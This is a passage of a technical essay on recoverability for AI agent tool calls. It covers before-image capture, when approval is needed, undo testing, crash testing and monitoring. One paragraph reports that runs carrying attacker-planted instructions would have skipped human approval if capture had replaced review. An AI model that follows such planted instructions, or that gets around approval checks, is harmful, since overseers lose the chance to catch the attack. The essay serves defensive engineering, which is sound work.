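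The most attractive way to reduce this overhead is to capture only what the undo needs, which avoids the read as well as the storage. If 600 of the 900 record updates add to a credit that has no upper limit, subtraction can undo them, and skipping their before-images saves 24 seconds and 1.2 MB. But the old values are a useful check on the subtraction and take up only 1.2 MB, so it seems better to keep them unless the extra reads run into a quota. MongoDB's customer had a much stronger case for leaving them out.

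### When to delay, ask or refuse instead

A before-image is worth capturing if

*p* · *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that somebody will need it, *L* is the loss it would prevent, and *c* is the cost of capturing and keeping it. Suppose one deletion in 1,000 is a mistake and recreating the file would take a day's work, worth $400. The before-image is then worth about 40 cents on average. Storing 1 GB for a month costs two cents, so the agent should save the file even though the copy takes ten seconds. If the file is a temporary one that a program can rebuild in a few minutes, the agent can delete it without a copy, and the log should note how to rebuild it.

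Approving a write usually takes longer than capturing the prior state. At ten seconds each, a person would need nearly three hours to check the 1,000 writes, while all the reads and copies would take about a minute and a half. Frequent requests also make people less careful. Bui warns that users who have to approve the same operations in every session end up approving everything automatically.

But having a before-image isn't always a good reason to skip approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs, some of which contained instructions planted by an attacker. They then assumed that the software saved a copy of a private file before adding text to it, and so no longer needed approval. This removed 15 approval requests. Only one came from the 1,209 ordinary runs, which still had 1,903 requests. The other 14 came from runs with planted instructions, where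 a person reviewing the request might have noticed the attack. All the runs used one older model, and few calls qualified for capture, so the proportions could be very different elsewhere.

A call that could cause a large loss needs protection even when capturing the prior state would take a lot of time or storage. Copying a 20 TB table at 100 MB per second, for example, would take more than two days. If an agent wants to delete that table, the best option is to soft-delete it now and delete it permanently only after somebody has reviewed the run. If the service has no soft delete, a person who understands the data should approve the deletion. Payments and messages that no before-image can reverse should need the same kind of approval.

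Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy follows a similar order. An agent may act alone if its call has no effect, and may act and then notify someone if the earlier state can be restored exactly. If it can only compensate for a change, it should ask first, unless somebody has approved a budget for such changes. It should ask before each change that is hard to recover from, and should never make an irreversible change without approval. If nobody is available to approve an irreversible call, or the person asked can't tell what it would destroy, the software should refuse it.

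## Testing whether the undo works

If an agent is allowed to change customer records without approval because the changes can be undone, somebody should test the undo before relying on it. The basic test is to put the data in a known state, run the call, undo it, and compare the result with the expected state. It is harder to decide what the expected state should be and to make sure the comparison would detect a difference.

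### What counts as equal

Suppose an undo restores contracts/412.pdf with the right contents but today's date. Whether it passes depends on what the tester requires, so the tester should write down the requirements before the first run.

| Property | delete_file | set_phone | Sensible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | The file's fingerprint is the same | The database may arrange its pages differently | Files only |
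| Logical content | The contract reads the same | The number is 555-0142 | Always |
| Permissions | Owner and access list | Who may read the record | Always |
| Ids | The path, and any file id that shared links use | Customer 412 | If anything refers to them |
| Timestamps | The date of the last change | The "last updated" field | Only if a program acts on them |

Waghmare and Sufi drew such a boundary for each of their recovery experiments. For Git, they compared the latest commit, the staged and working files, and the markers of an unfinished merge, but not Git's internal history of branch movements. For SQLite, they compared tables and rows, but not the layout of the database file. Writing the boundary down can be useful in itself. When the testers in *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (2018) asked file-system developers what should survive a crash, some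 wrote down their guarantees for the first time.

Colombo and Pace, in *Recovery within Long Running Transactions*, review formal versions of the same idea. One treats two states as equal if they match under a relation ~ that the designer chooses. If *f* is the call and *u* the undo, the requirement for a starting state *x* is

*u*(*f*(*x*)) ~ *x*

Another definition, from Korth and colleagues in 1990, looks at the transactions that depend on the reversed one. They should turn out as if it had never run. For a test in which a colleague makes a later change *g*, this suggests

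*u*(*g*(*f*(*x*))) ~ *g*(*x*)

This states the goal of selective undo as a test. The formula assumes that the colleague would have made the same change even if the agent hadn't made its own, which isn't always true.

### A procedure for one tool

1. List the properties that must match.
2. Prepare a test record with distinctive values, and some neighbouring records that the call shouldn't touch. Give the test file an access list that differs from its folder's default, or the test won't detect a lost one.
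3. Read and save the whole state, using a separate program with its own credential.
4. Run the call with the agent's usual software and permissions. Read the state again and check that it changed as expected.
5. Introduce the later change, fault or delay that the scenario requires.
6. Run the undo with the permissions it would have in a real incident.
7. Read the state a third time. Compare it with the expected state, and check that the undo reported its own result correctly.

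Using a separate program for the comparison matters because undo software that omits a field when saving will probably also omit it when comparing. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) judged agent software by a record of changes kept at the target service, separate from the software's own log.

The tester should also record messages and payments that leave the system. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) checks both the final state and the history of effects, since a correct final state can hide a duplicate effect. Li notes that a double charge still happened even if somebody later refunds it. Undoing set_phone may likewise send a second text if the service texts customers whenever their number changes.

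### The test matrix

The expected results below assume that undoing set_phone restores the old number only if nobody has changed it since, and that undoing delete_file writes only to a path where no file exists.

| Scenario | Expected for set_phone | Expected for delete_file | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later change | 555-0142 is back and no other field differs | The same bytes, owner and access list are back at the same path | The restored state differs from the first |
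| Later change elsewhere (a new postal address; an edit to another contract) | 555-0142 is back and the new address stays | The file is back and the other contract keeps its edit | Everything matches the starting state, so the colleague's work is gone |
| Later change to the same item (555-0123; a new contracts/412.pdf) | The undo stops, reports a conflict and leaves 555-0123 | The undo stops, leaves the new file and keeps the saved copy | The undo reports success |
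| Capture unavailable | The call doesn't run and the number is still 555-0142 | The call doesn't run and the file is still there | The data has changed but the log has no before-image |
| Crash at each step | The log matches the number or marks the call "unresolved"; once settled, an undo gives 555-0142 | The file is in place, or a complete copy is in storage | The service shows a change that the log can't account for |
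| Second undo | Nothing changes and the undo reports "already reversed" | The same | Somebody's deliberate later change disappears |
| Expired recovery window | The undo reports that the copy is gone and writes nothing | The same | The number is blank, or an empty file appears |

Running the undo twice in a row is too easy a test for set_phone. The first undo restores 555-0142, so the second finds no 555-0199 to replace. In a harder test, a colleague enters 555-0199 again after the first undo because the customer has confirmed that it was correct. The second undo then finds the value it is meant to replace, and only the "reversed" mark in the log can stop it. For delete_file, the colleague should deliberately delete the restored contract before the second undo runs.

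A developer can test an expired undo window by shortening the retention period on a test system to a few minutes. The test should cover every copy the undo might use, including any in the service's trash.

### A crash at each step

SQLite's *How SQLite Is Tested* describes a systematic way to choose the failure points. The test software simulates a failure after the first disk operation, lets the database recover, and checks that the change happened either completely or not at all. It then moves the failure one operation later and repeats the test until the change finishes without reaching the failure. Other tests cause a second failure during recovery from the first.

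To test an agent's log, the tester can stop the software after each step of the write-ahead procedure, then after each step of the undo. A lost reply from the service needs a separate test because the agent's software keeps running when it happens. Requiring an all-or-nothing result, as SQLite does, is too strict for an outside service, where "unresolved" may be the only accurate log entry for a while.

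The timing makes a large difference. Sah and colleagues compared simple retries with a method that checks the service first, on four workflows with several steps. They counted only trials in which the agent completed the same task without a fault:

| When the fault occurred | Recovered with simple retries | Recovered by checking first |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
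| After the change, before the reply | 43% | 75% |

Four workflows are too few for the exact percentages to be reliable, and the 26% came entirely from one of them. But the two methods would have scored the same in a test that cut the connection only before the change. UndoBench also lists faults during compensation, which are closest to an interrupted undo, but Sah and colleagues haven't tested them yet.

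Tests also need to count unknown outcomes, not just duplicate changes. When Xu switched off the step that checks the service after a crash, the software still made no duplicates. But when it crashed between making a change and logging the entry confirming it, the outcome was left unknown in all 100 cases. In another test, Xu made the software fail to save its evidence of the result, and 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. The software tries to save that evidence only after sending the call, so the data could already have changed. Storage failures before and after the call therefore need separate tests. If storage fails before the call, the data must be unchanged. If it fails afterward, an unresolved entry is acceptable as long as the before-image is intact.

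Xu ran 7,513 trials on each of two platforms but built them from only 24 cases, so the number of trials is better evidence that the software behaves consistently than that it handles many kinds of task.

### Checking that the comparison can fail

A comparison may find no difference because it doesn't cover the data that changed. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, replayed 200 recorded episodes in which an agent's code had failed partway, and used database snapshots to check whether the agent's next steps did damage. At first their snapshot tool skipped large tables, so changes to shopping carts never appeared, and some empty snapshots made data look deleted. Positive controls, tests with a known answer, exposed these faults. They had also labelled seven episodes harmless because the snapshots matched, although the agent had written to tables that the snapshots didn't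 cover.

Two controls take almost no effort. In the first, the tester runs the call but skips the undo, and the comparison must fail. In the second, the tester changes nothing, and the comparison must pass. If it fails, something else is changing the data, perhaps a nightly job.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, used both kinds of control on agents that revise their own instructions. They had a language model score training data, partly on whether a few examples dominated it. The score was 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data was, and stayed at 0.250 when they removed every mention of balance from the prompt. The software reported no error. In the do-nothing control, about 5% of test tasks had a different outcome on a second run, because an agent doesn't behave identically every time. Restoring a saved copy of the instructions did no worse than that,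 but three undos that a model wrote without the saved copy changed the outcome of about 16 percentage points more tasks than the control did.

Searching the log for repeated calls can't replace comparing the data. Of the 30 harmful recoveries that Trofimov and Novikov confirmed from the snapshots, 20 duplicated an effect, four destroyed existing data and six made a new, wrong change. A rule that looked for repeated calls caught 41% of all the harm they found.

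### What such tests found in Git, SQLite and web browsers

Waghmare and Sufi ran six tools from real MCP servers through 16 scenarios, with two small text samples in each. When they repeated the whole test, they got the same 32 results. They chose the scenarios to challenge particular claims about undo, so the results are useful for finding exceptions to those claims but not for estimating how often undo fails in practice.

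Git's manual gives the command `git reset --soft HEAD^` for undoing a commit, and it worked on an ordinary commit with both samples. It moves the branch back but leaves the staged and working files alone. With a pending merge, in which Git has combined two lines of work but not yet committed the result, the branch and files came back with both samples, but the three markers of the merge (MERGE_HEAD, MERGE_MSG and MERGE_MODE) did not. A test that compared only files would have passed, yet the next commit would be an ordinary one, with no record that the second line of work was part of it.

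Another exception was git_reset, which unstages files that the user has selected for the next commit. Adding a file again normally reversed the call. But if the user had staged one version and then kept editing, adding the file again staged the newer version. This happened with both samples. To reverse the call in that case, the log needs the file's staged contents as well as its name.

In SQLite, dropping an automatically numbered table left behind an empty internal table called sqlite_sequence. This happened with both samples, but only when the dropped table used the AUTOINCREMENT option. SQLite stores the highest row number in sqlite_sequence so that it never gives two rows the same number. The undo fails a test that compares every table but passes one that compares only customer data.

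A leftover of this kind can be useful. Without the AUTOINCREMENT option, SQLite usually numbers a new row one above the highest number in use. If an undo deletes the newest customer, number 871, the next customer also gets 871, and an old invoice for 871 then appears to belong to the new customer. With the option, the next customer gets 872. A test that undoes a creation should therefore create another record afterwards and check that it doesn't reuse the deleted id.

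**Browser drafts.** An agent that works in a web browser may close a tab containing an unsent draft. Waghmare and Sufi tested two drafts in five kinds of editor:

| How the page kept the draft | Open the address again, all three browsers | Reopen the closed tab, Chromium and Firefox | Reopen the closed tab, Safari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text box, nothing saved | Lost | Complete | Lost |
| Text box, saved for the session | Lost | Complete | Lost |
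| Text box, saved locally at every edit | Complete | Complete | Complete |
| Text box, only the first edit saved | First edit only | Complete | First edit only |
| Rich-text editor, nothing saved | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The researchers ran 46 cases each in Chromium and Firefox, including browser restarts, and 20 in Safari. Repeating a case always gave the same result. After a restart with the same user profile, the unsaved text box was empty in Chromium and Firefox too. The researchers operated Safari through its ordinary menus but automated the other two, so the differences in results may not come from the browsers alone.

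The registry labels closing a tab "hard to recover" whatever is in it. Recovery is easier than that label implies if the page saves every edit, but harder in the rich-text editor. An agent could save the draft's text before closing the tab, so that recovery doesn't depend on the page.

None of these experiments covered crashes, expired retention, changed permissions or simultaneous writes, so those rows of the matrix need their own tests.

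### Why 738 correct answers prove little

The classification software passed 738 rule checks. These covered 633 distinct inputs, including missing arguments and arguments of the wrong type, so they are a good way to catch programming errors. But their expected answers came from the software's own rules, so they couldn't have exposed the Git exception.

The registry's draft label for git_commit is "restorable". A check of that label would pass if the software returned "restorable", even if nobody had started a merge. If somebody changed the label to "irreversible", the expected answer would change with it and the check would still pass. Only running the commit and its undo revealed the missing markers.

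### Measures for a running system

Tests before launch can't detect a storage credential that expires in March or a service that adds a field in June. Four measures help to find such problems:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Writes with a confirmed capture | Writes whose before-image was safe before the call, divided by all writes that need one | A sudden fall for one tool, or many empty before-images |
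| Restored in drills | Sampled log entries that restore correctly, divided by all entries sampled | Recent entries restore but older ones don't |
| Later work lost | Other people's changes that an undo erased | Any number above zero |
| Time to restore | From the first report of a mistake to a checked restoration | A few cases take far longer than the rest |

The count of all writes should come from the service's own history where possible. If it comes from the agent's log, a write that bypassed the log is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the share can stay at 100%. Comparing the service's history with the agent's log also reveals changes at the service that have no finished log entry, which Xu calls orphaned effects.

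An administrator can run drills by restoring randomly chosen entries into a spare copy of the data, or by using a test customer if an outside service doesn't allow copies. If one undo in ten were broken, 30 random drills would still all succeed about 4% of the time, so 30 successes only rule out failure rates above about 10%. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 successes. It makes sense to run more drills on tools that can cause large losses, and to report each tool separately so that hundreds of easy phone number restorations don't hide a broken file restoration.

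An undo can erase work done after the agent's change and still report success, so the loss is easy to miss. The software can detect it by comparing the copy it took just before the undo with both the agent's after-image and the final result. Tests should also count the undos that stop and wait for a person, since each one leaves a mistake in place.

Time to restore should include the time spent finding a usable copy and someone with permission to write it back. Xu's software settled interrupted actions in a median of 0.28 seconds on Linux and 1.09 seconds on Windows, but those times begin when recovery starts. Railway's chief executive cited 30 minutes for the PocketOS restoration, but it took two or three days measured from the first report.
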